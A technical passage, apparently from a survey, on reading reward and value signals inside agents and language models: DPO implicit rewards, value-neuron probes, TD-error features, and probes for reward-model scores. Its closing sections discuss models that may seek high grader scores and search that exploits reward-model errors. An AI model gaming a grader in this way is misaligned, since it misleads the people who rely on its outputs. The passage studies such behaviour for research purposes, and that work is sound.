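The two designs also differ in what their reward predictions show about the agent's behaviour after the lamp is moved. Suppose the reward predictor gives a high reward for reaching the lamp in its new place and none for reaching the empty cell. MuZero's search uses these predictions as soon as the agent faces the new layout, so they are evidence about what it will do there, provided that the search explores both routes. Dreamer's actor learned from rollouts that started in recorded states, where the lamp was still in that cell. The prediction for the new layout may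 never have been used to train the actor, so the actor could go to the cell even though the predictor gives a higher reward for reaching the lamp.

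## The implicit reward in language models trained by direct preference optimization

Unlike MuZero and Dreamer, a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) has no output that predicts reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and derived the implicit reward that researchers can calculate instead.

### Deriving the implicit reward

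DPO starts from the same objective as PPO training with a reward model. Let x be a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) its reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, usually a copy from before preference training. The aim is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over the answers that π writes. The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence of π from π_ref, so the second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

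This problem has an exact solution. Multiply the reference probability of every answer by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the total, a sum over all possible answers to the prompt. With this definition, the objective for one prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at 0, when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

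r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible text, but DPO doesn't need it because it learns only from comparisons. The usual model of human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. The remaining part is the implicit reward:

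r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO minimizes −log σ(margin), where the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. An ordinary reward model trains on the same loss, with its own output in place of the implicit reward.

Implicit rewards have no common zero point across prompts because of the cancelled term. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the true rewards do. If the true rewards were 101 and 100, the policy and the implicit rewards would be the same. A reader can therefore use implicit rewards to compare answers to the same prompt, but not answers to different prompts.

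### Two worked cases

The implicit reward measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the current probability. Two invented cases with β = 0.1 show the difference.

| Answer | Log-probability under the reference | Log-probability after training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, chosen | −40 | −42 | −0.2 |
| Case 1, rejected | −45 | −55 | −1.0 |
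| Case 2, chosen | −70 | −60 | 1.0 |
| Case 2, rejected | −50 | −50 | 0 |

In case 1, the margin is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37. But both answers have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 7 and the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which no rater compared.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. When they first fine-tuned it on good summaries, as is usual, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO while the margin grew. They explain that the average implicit reward of answers sampled from the reference model equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference. If the reference has learned to write answers like the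 chosen ones, the chosen answers' implicit rewards should also fall on average. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the chosen summaries' implicit rewards stayed above zero. A negative implicit reward therefore doesn't show that training discouraged an answer.

In case 2, the margin is 1.0 in favour of the chosen answer. But the log-probabilities are now −60 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one, so the model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times likelier to write the rejected answer. Training has reduced this factor from e²⁰, about 485 million. Someone who looked only at the implicit reward would still wrongly predict that the model is more likely to write the chosen answer.

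The loss does little to correct this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one only when the loss falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the chosen one. In case 2, c is 20, so the loss has to fall from its present 0.31 to 0.13, which means raising the margin from 1 to 2. The training signal for a pair also shrinks as its margin grows, with its weight falling from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem as a negative target. If the reference model favours the rejected answer, the trained model can reach a low loss while still favouring that answer, only less strongly.

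Even perfect training may leave the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer the chosen answer in case 2. The best possible margin is then log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's by 13.9, less than the 20 needed. The model would still be about 460 times more likely to write the rejected answer, even though its implicit reward matched the raters' preferences exactly.

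### How preference-tuned models rank answers

Case 2 is common. Chen and colleagues distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, from ranking accuracy, the share in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60 per cent on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 40 and 42 per cent. Ranking accuracy is low partly because raters tend to prefer longer answers, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. After a correction for length, the same models scored 53 or 54 per cent.

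Chen and colleagues also followed individual pairs while they trained three smaller or older models with DPO. In the run they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially wrong rankings by the time held-out loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

Ranking accuracy is itself a limited guide to behaviour. An answer with a log-probability of −50 has a probability of about 2 in 10²², so the model in case 2 will almost certainly write neither answer. Users care about the text the model does write. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's own answer to a competitor's. Both rose early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. At that stage, neither the margins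 nor the rankings on the training pairs showed that the model's answers were getting worse.

### The token-level reading

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward also splits into one score per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues worked out what these scores mean. A language model's logits, the raw numbers from which it computes token probabilities, act as action values Q if the model is soft-optimal, with β as the temperature. The score of token a after text s is then

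β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. The right-hand side is an undiscounted TD error. It is also the reward after potential-based shaping, with V as the potential.

Suppose a model answers in two tokens. The first picks one of two methods and the second gives one of two results, and the reference chooses evenly at both steps. The only reward is 1, for the right method followed by the right result. With β = 1, the value is 0.36 at the start, 0.62 after the right method and 0 after the wrong one. An optimal policy therefore gives these scores:

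| Token | True reward | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | 0 | 0.26 |
| Right result after it | 1 | 0.38 |
| Wrong result after it | 0 | −0.62 |
| Wrong method | 0 | −0.36 |

The right method gets a positive score because it makes the reward more likely, although it receives no reward itself. The scores would be the same if the reward of 1 were split between the two tokens in certain other ways, because such reward shaping changes neither the policy nor the preferences between whole answers. A high score therefore shows that a token raises the answer's expected reward, not that raters liked that token.

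Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing the salary offered from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. Both errors stood out in the token scores, which were similar elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The result is encouraging, but it rests on a few hand-picked texts.

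The paper also shows that searching for the answer with the highest total probability is equivalent to searching with the learned reward and value, including the penalty for departing from the reference model. Beam search, which extends several promising partial answers in parallel, raised win rates by 10 to 15 per cent with five beams. With more beams, the answers became much longer and the win rates fell, which is consistent with the search exploiting errors in the learned reward. This search ranks answers by the tuned model's probability, which reflects the reference model's habits as well as the implicit reward.

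### Token scores as process rewards

A process reward scores the intermediate steps of an answer. People usually have to label those steps by hand, so deriving the scores from whole-answer labels would save work. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how to train an implicit process reward model using only labels for correct and incorrect answers. But *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the token rewards from such models fit the training data well but often generalize poorly, and it attributes the problem to noise. A single label for a long answer provides little information about which of its several hundred tokens deserved credit.

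The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward at successive points in a training run. The ranking gradually came to resemble the final one, but the top 20 per cent of tokens at earlier points overlapped only partly with the final top 20 per cent. Using the scores to find the decisive words in an answer may therefore give different words for an earlier version of the model than for the final one.

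*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) applies the log-ratio to models trained by reinforcement learning in general, by comparing a trained model with its base version. It reports useful scores for the steps of tool-using agents, without extra training. But the exact relation to reward does not hold for these agents, because a tool's reply can be random. If a search finds the right document half the time, a lucky result raises the chance of success, but no token's log-ratio includes this gain because the model did not choose the result. The values in the equation above then no longer cancel along the sequence, and the sum of the scores differs from the reward by an amount that depends on luck.

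### Implicit and explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that gives a score. In principle, it can represent the same preferences as the implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from the same three language models, with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score.

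On new examples from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model performed about equally well, with the explicit model doing better in 52 per cent of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most. The implicit reward also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the source of the answers.

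A gap of this size can affect later training. In iterative DPO, a reward model labels answers that the language model has just written, and the language model is then trained on those labels with DPO. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds starting from a DPO model that won 10.1 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4. The win rate rose to 13.9 per cent when an explicit reward model labelled the answers, and to 11.1 per cent when the DPO model's own implicit reward was used instead.

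The implicit reward has also performed poorly in newer tests. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4 per cent, while the best explicit reward model listed alongside it scored 70.0. These models had different training data, so the comparison is less controlled than Lin and colleagues' experiments. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) examined the size of the margins as well as their sign. Three variants of DPO ordered 71 to 72 per cent of pairs correctly, but their margins correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with the true differences in quality. A large margin is therefore weak evidence that one answer is much better than the other.

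#### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

One proposed explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has a harder task to learn. Its score depends on its probabilities, so it might have to learn to write good answers in order to recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general.

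Each prompt described a network of points. The chosen answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer was an invalid ordering of the same points. After training, the implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward model. But when the researchers had the same language model write cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

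The explanation is the same as in case 2. To favour correct answers by a margin of δ, the model needs to make them at most exp(δ/β) times more likely than they were under the reference model. With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is again about 22,000. If the reference model would write a correct cycle once in 10²⁰ attempts, the trained model would write one about twice in 10¹⁶. The implicit reward therefore detects Hamiltonian cycles very well, even though the model almost never produces them. Anyone who read the implicit reward as the goal the model pursues would expect the model to write valid cycles at least sometimes.

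#### Reliance on particular words

Razin and colleagues found a better explanation in how each kind of model learns. Training an explicit model changes the score of an unseen answer according to how similar its internal representation is to those of the training answers. Two answers that mean the same usually have similar representations, so their scores tend to rise together. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Probabilities must sum to 1, so if the model becomes more likely to begin with "Yes", it becomes less likely to begin with "Sure". An answer can therefore lose implicit reward because its words differ from those of a chosen answer, even if it means the same.

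They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement in four fixed wordings, and the rejected answers expressed disagreement in four others. Both kinds of model ranked every pair correctly on these wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models had reversed the order rather than simply failed to generalize.

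In more realistic tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the results depended on what had changed since training. One kind of change was in wording, which covered paraphrases, translations and, for the models trained on mathematics, a different set of mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
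| General chat | Change of wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Change of wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

So implicit rewards don't always generalize worse. After training on chat, they were clearly better on mathematics and code, though Razin and colleagues leave open why. After training on mathematics, neither kind of reward did much better than guessing on chat and code. The chat results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap within the training dataset and a consistent gap outside it. Their outside datasets were mostly other collections of chats and summaries, which may have differed from the training data more in wording than in subject. That could explain the disagreement, but so could differences in training settings.

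### Dependence on the reference model

The implicit reward depends on both the tuned model and the reference model, so replacing the reference changes it even if the tuned model stays the same. In case 2, the tuned model gives the two answers log-probabilities of −60 and −50. The table shows its implicit rewards relative to three references.

| Reference | Its log-probabilities, chosen and rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin |
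|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | −70 and −50 | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 |
| Another model | −55 and −50 | −0.5 and 0 | −0.5 |
| None | 0 and 0 | −6 and −5 | −1.0 |

The last row follows a convention in *Reward Auditor* (2025), which sets the reference probability to 1 when the reference model is unavailable. The score is then the tuned model's log-probability times β. This score is better for predicting what the model would write but worse for measuring what preference training taught it, because it is also higher for short and commonplace answers. Not knowing β is less serious, because a wrong value rescales all the scores without changing their order.

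Developers don't always keep or publish the reference model, and there may be more than one. In iterative training, each round can start from the model the previous round produced, so the implicit reward measured against the latest reference reflects only the latest round. If an early round taught the model to refuse a certain request and later rounds didn't change this, this reward would be close to 0 for refusing, however reliably the model refuses.

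The reference term doesn't explain why implicit rewards are weak scorers, however. Razin and colleagues also trained implicit reward models without it, and they still did worse than explicit ones.

### An internal estimate or a redescription

The derivation started from a reward and arrived at the policy that is optimal for it, but it also works in reverse for any policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the lemma that a model is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, provided that the reference model can produce any text that the model can. This is true however the model was made. If someone added random noise to a language model's weights, the damaged model would be optimal for an implicit reward that favours whatever garbled text the noise had made more likely. Maximizing its implicit reward is therefore no evidence that a model has a goal.

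The finished model does not compute the implicit reward. It computes its own next-token probabilities but not the reference model's, which the reward also depends on, and it would write the same text if nobody had kept the reference model. A critic network does compute its output, which can be wrong about the return. The implicit reward can't be wrong as a description of how training changed the policy, because it is defined as that change.

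DPO trains the implicit reward to predict people's preferences, with the same loss as any reward model. This is why it can rank answers that weren't in the training data. Its predictions can be wrong, and researchers can measure how often they match raters' choices. The implicit reward is also an exact record of which answers training made more or less likely. Neither fact means that the model uses it as an expectation while writing. A DPO model might separately represent how much people would approve of its answer, but a researcher would have to look for that in its activations with a probe.

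The paraphrase test shows that the implicit reward can be a misleading guide to a model's goals. Suppose a model has learned to agree with every statement, always using one of the four trained wordings. The probabilities of all other wordings must fall, and those that express agreement may fall furthest because the model would otherwise have used them. The implicit reward would then rank a paraphrased disagreement above a paraphrased agreement, as it did in the experiment, and a reader might conclude that the model prefers to disagree. To test whether the model pursues agreement or only repeats certain phrases, a researcher could block the trained wordings and see whether it still agrees in other words.

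## Probing language models for their expected success at a task

A language model without a critic may still contain information about how likely it is to succeed. Pretraining could produce this information because distinguishing flawed calculations from sound ones helps a model predict whether a correction or a conclusion comes next. Reinforcement learning could strengthen it, because a model that detects early that its approach is failing can switch to another.

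The link between token probabilities and action values is a weaker reason to expect a value estimate in a language model. It yields only advantages, and a model can use those to pick good tokens without estimating the value of its position. Whether a given model has such an estimate therefore has to be tested. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tested this with probes in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*.

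### Training a probe on correctness

The researchers had language models solve problems that a program can check. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and the probe learned to estimate this reward from the activations of one layer. Such a probe can learn from final correctness alone, with the result as the label for every token. Xu and colleagues used a TD loss instead, which for one answer is

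Σ (γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁))² + (r − V(s_end))²

Here V is the probe's output, sₜ is the problem plus the first t tokens of the answer, s_end is the finished answer and r is its reward. The discount factor is 0.99999, so discounting has little effect. As in TD learning for a critic, the loss compares each estimate with the next one, and compares only the last estimate with the actual reward.

The probe has two layers, with 1,024 units in the first. That is about the size of the larger probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, which predicted random labels almost as accurately as real ones. Memorizing labels doesn't help here because the test problems are new. But a probe this flexible might estimate a problem's difficulty from its topic and wording, even if the model itself never does.

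### Value neurons

The researchers tested the probe by reading its output before the model began its answer. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen problem the model goes on to solve than to a randomly chosen one it fails. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

They then removed the probe's inputs step by step, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The AUC stayed roughly level even when less than 1 per cent of the inputs remained. Xu and colleagues call the remaining inputs value neurons. Strictly, they are coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its output. The result held for mathematics, science questions, code and instruction following, and for Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters.

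A flat curve shows that these coordinates are enough for the forecast, but the other 99 per cent may contain the same information. If they do, a probe trained on them might do just as well. Showing that the information is concentrated in a few coordinates therefore also requires testing a probe on the rest.

The value neurons also overlapped across tasks and related models. Xu and colleagues measured overlap as the number of coordinates two sets share, divided by the number in either set. For the top 1 per cent, the overlap between the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and a version tuned by reinforcement learning was 0.28, compared with 0.005 by chance. This means the two equal-sized sets shared about 44 per cent of their members. Much of what the probe reads was therefore probably in place before any reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to predict text.

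### What the forecast is based on

The table compares ways of predicting success before the model starts its answer. Each figure is the average AUC across four models with up to 8 billion parameters. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and ARC contains science questions.

| Predictor | MATH500 | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on all coordinates | 0.66 | 0.54 |
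| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The linear probe reimplements the method in *No Answer Needed* (2025), which predicts from the question alone whether the model's answer will be correct. On both datasets it did worse than question length, which can be measured without access to the model. The value neurons beat question length by only 0.03 AUC on MATH500, and this gap could be due to chance because the held-out fifth of the data is 100 problems. The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because the researchers report the AUC at whichever number of remaining inputs worked best.

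These forecasts come from the second to fourth layers, where the network has done little of its processing, so they may mostly reflect how hard a question looks. Training a probe on one model's activations to predict whether a different model succeeds would test this. If that probe does as well as one trained to predict the model's own success, it is detecting the question's difficulty rather than anything about the model's abilities. Later in an answer, the activations contain more information to predict from. At the last token of finished solutions to another set of mathematics problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

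The low figures for the first token's probability make sense because a model can be almost certain that its next word is "the" while writing a proof that will fail. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) describes "entropy neurons", which have unusually large weights and act on the network's final normalization step to scale down the scores of the possible next tokens. Such neurons change how confident the output is without any estimate of whether the answer will be right.

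#### Transfer to new tasks

A probe that predicts success only on the dataset it was trained on may depend on quirks of that dataset. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MATH500 and applied it unchanged to GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for question length and 0.64 for the model's stated confidence. The probe therefore transfers, but both datasets consist of mathematics problems, and its advantage over question length is again small. A harder test would be to apply a probe trained on mathematics to code or factual questions.

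Related work has found other signals of correctness inside models. According to Xu and colleagues, *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that reliably predict when a model will make something up, and *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2026) trained a classifier to predict correctness from a model's unwritten intermediate reasoning. Xu and colleagues also cite a finding that simple probes generalize better to unfamiliar tasks than features from sparse autoencoders (described below).

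### "Dopamine neurons" and sudden changes in the forecast

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to detect changes in expected success. They split each solution into paragraphs and estimated the value at the end of each one by sampling continuations, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed when started before a paragraph and 6 of 8 succeed when started after it, the value rises from 0.25 to 0.75, a TD error of 0.5. The probe learned to predict the TD error from the paragraph's average activations. The coordinates it relied on most are the "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells whose firing resembles a TD error.

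The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs with a TD error above 0.3 or below −0.3. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, because estimates from a few continuations vary even when nothing has changed. But most reasoning steps barely alter the chance of success, so these paragraphs are unusual, and someone monitoring a model would not know in advance which ones they are.

Even on the selected paragraphs, the rank correlation between the probe's output and the TD error averaged only 0.28 over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. It was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1, which admits more ordinary paragraphs. The plots look more impressive, but they show only a few chosen solutions. In these, one coordinate in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a decisive step and dips when it makes a mistake. The same coordinate turned up again on a second set of mathematics problems.

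The probe was still useful for search. The model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and continued with the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on held-out MATH500 problems rose from 72.2 to 77.8 per cent. Choosing by the log-ratio between the tuned model and its base, which is the implicit reward without its factor β, gave 75.0 per cent. Another probe, trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7 to 94.4 per cent. These experiments used an outside program to choose the text based on the forecast, so they don't show whether the model uses the forecast when it writes alone.

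### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons affect the model's performance by setting the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model tuned by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, by the size of their weights, or by Wanda, a method for choosing which parts of a network to cut. The intact model solves 75.2 per cent of MATH500.

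| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Mean | 20.3% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

In a further control, Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next token and removed the coordinates it relied on most. Accuracy stayed at 76.4 per cent on average, so the coordinates a probe relies on most aren't always ones the model needs. They conclude that the value neurons are necessary for reasoning and specifically related to reward.

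The first conclusion is well supported for this model, but the second doesn't follow. A model that could no longer tell how well it was doing might persist with a bad method or fail to check its work, but it should still be able to add. An accuracy of 1.2 per cent suggests that the ablation broke something more basic than a forecast of success. Every later layer reads the residual stream, and one coordinate can carry parts of many features. Setting it to zero removes all those parts, and may also give the later layers inputs unlike any in training.

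The harm also varied with the task. In layer 2, removing the value neurons lowered accuracy on ARC's science questions by 16.0 percentage points, from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent, compared with 38.2 points on MATH500. This difference could reflect general damage to the model rather than specific damage to reasoning, because a science question may need only a short answer, whereas a solution to a competition problem can take hundreds of tokens and a single error can ruin it. If an ablation added a 1 per cent risk of a fatal error at each token, a 20-token answer would avoid such errors 82 per cent of the time and a 300-token answer only 5 per cent of the time.

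Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. One is that value neurons may just be coordinates with large activations. Such coordinates have more effect on a probe's output, so the probe may come to rely on them, and removing them would also disturb the model more. The evidence is mixed. In layer 2, removing the model's extremely large activations did no harm, and the most damaging of four such controls reduced performance by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. In layer 3, however, the Wanda control, which takes activation size into account, reduced performance by 27.0 points, more than two fifths of the drop from removing the value neurons.

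Large activations would also help explain why sets of value neurons overlap. These activations tend to occur in the same coordinates whatever the text, and fine-tuning rarely moves them. A probe that favoured large activations would therefore select similar coordinates for mathematics and science questions, and for a base model and the models fine-tuned from it.

The other confound is instability. Language models write a different answer each time, so a probe trained on a new sample of answers may select different coordinates. If the selection changes a lot, it is hard to say which coordinates are the value neurons.

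The researchers also report that removing value neurons from earlier layers disrupts the dopamine neuron in layer 5, while removing random neurons hardly affects it. They zeroed 20 per cent of the coordinates in that experiment. If removing 1 per cent can ruin the model's solutions, removing 20 per cent should disturb almost anything downstream, whether or not it is related to reward.

A more informative intervention would change only the forecast. For example, a researcher could shift the activations just enough to raise the probe's output from 0.3 to 0.8 partway through a shaky solution. If the model uses the forecast, it should then check its work less or stop trying alternatives, but its arithmetic should stay as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues mention this kind of steering as a natural next step.

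### TD errors in a model that learns from its prompt

In all these experiments, the researchers defined the value and trained the probe to predict it. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied something closer to the model's own learning signal in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025). A language model can learn a game from a record of earlier rounds in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The researchers tested whether Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, computes TD errors while it does this.

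The main game has two steps. The first choice, left or right, leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points. The second choice earns points. Llama was prompted to get as many points as possible. It played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds, and often found the best strategy. A Q-learning program fitted to Llama's choices predicted them slightly better than one that counted only immediate points. On average, the Q-learning program gave the choices in a whole run about four times the probability that the other program did.

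The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 blocks. This is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. They then searched for features that rose and fell with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning program, and switched off the ones they found to see how Llama's behaviour changed. They did the same in two other tasks.

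| Task | What Llama does | Correlation of the features with TD errors | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | Chooses moves to earn points | 0.58 | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| 5-by-5 grid | Predicts the moves of a Q-learning agent | At least 0.75, for four features | Worse predictions |
| Random walk among 15 linked words | Predicts the next word | 0.60 | Accuracy falls from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent, where 25 is the best possible |

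In the two-step game, the feature jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the moves halfway through, as a TD error should. But its correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors means that the two share only about a third of their variation. The TD errors also come from a program fitted to Llama's choices, which predicts those choices imperfectly. Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analysis with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B and found similar features, although neither model played the two-step game as well as Llama did.

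The interventions are gentler than zeroing 1 per cent of a layer, since most remove one feature. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in the same block that had the lowest correlation with TD errors, which had little effect. This control is weak because such a feature may hardly be active in the task. A better control would be a feature that is as active as the TD feature but tracks something else, such as the round number. In the random walk, a strong correlation with TD errors reappeared soon after the block where the feature had been switched off, yet Llama's predictions stayed worse. Either the removed feature carried something besides the TD error, or the later copy came too late to help.

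Llama learned to predict the agent even when the researchers used a 7-by-7 grid with a new starting point in every round. Looking up past moves works no better than chance in that setup, so the result is evidence against the simpler explanation that Llama looks up its best round so far and repeats the moves.

The other two tasks matter most for whether a value signal reveals a goal. On the grid, Llama observes the Q-learning agent and tracks that agent's value estimates, but receives no reward when the agent reaches its goal. Someone who found these features without knowing the task might conclude that reaching a corner of the grid was Llama's own goal.

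The random walk has no rewards, so its TD error is for the successor representation, a table of how often a walker starting from each place can expect to visit every other place, with later visits counting for less. An agent can learn this table with the rule it would use for values, replacing the reward with a count of visits. A feature that behaves like a TD error may therefore track changes in any long-range forecast, and Demircan and colleagues suggest that such forecasts help a model predict text.

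### Correctness as the researcher's choice

Xu and colleagues chose correctness as the reward. They could have given a reward of 1 to answers that were short, or that agreed with the user, and a probe might have predicted those outcomes equally well. Probes can predict many outcomes from the same activations, so predicting one of them doesn't show that the model is aiming for it. Correctness is a reasonable guess at what a model tuned to solve mathematics problems pursues, but that guess comes from knowing how the model was trained rather than from the probe.

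A researcher could distinguish between some of the things a probe might be tracking by training it on honest attempts, then telling the model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the model obeys, the probe's output before the answer begins should depend on what it has been tracking.

| What the probe tracks | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the question is | High | Low |
| Whether the coming answer will be correct | Low | Low |
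| Whether the model will do what it is trying to do | High | High |

The second row resembles the case of the agent that walked to the lamp after the designer had moved it. That agent correctly estimated a value of zero while achieving the goal it was pursuing. Only the third pattern would suggest a signal tied to the model's own aim, and the researcher would still have to change the signal to learn whether it affects what the model writes.

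## Probing language models for reward-model scores and expected approval

For most tasks outside mathematics and code, a language model's reward depends on a grader's judgement. The grader may be a person, a reward model or another language model, and it sometimes gives bad texts high scores. If a probe predicts those scores from a model's activations, it may have found any of three things:

- Quality: how good the text is, which usually goes with a high score.
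- Predicted score: how the grader would rate the text, including any features the grader overrates.
- Score-seeking: the model's disposition to write whatever it expects to score highly.

A model can predict scores without aiming for high ones, just as a film critic can predict which films will win prizes without wanting to make films.

### An experiment to separate them

Suppose a reward model overrates recipes that contain chocolate, even when the chocolate ruins the dish. Most good recipes still score well, so on ordinary texts a probe that tracks quality looks much like one that tracks the predicted score. To tell the two probes apart, a researcher needs texts on which quality and score diverge.

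| Text | Output if the probe tracks quality | Output if it tracks the predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful soup recipe without chocolate | High | Low |
| Careless soup recipe with chocolate | Low | High |

A probe trained on such recipes could succeed just by detecting the word "chocolate", which any language model represents. The researcher should therefore train the probe on texts affected by the grader's other biases and save the recipes for testing it.

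As a control, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on activations from the base model, which has had no training on feedback. If this probe predicts the scores equally well, the information was already present in the base model. If only the tuned model's probe rates the chocolate soup highly, the tuned model has probably learned something about this grader.

Testing whether a model seeks high scores requires an intervention. A researcher could convince the model that the grader now dislikes chocolate and then ask for a recipe. A model that seeks high scores would leave the chocolate out, whereas one that adds it from habit would still include it.

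### Learned feedback patterns

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how accurately a model learns the preferences behind its feedback. By a learned feedback pattern they mean a pattern in the activations that arises during this training and improves performance on the task. They fine-tuned small models, with 70 million to about 2 billion parameters, on three tasks:

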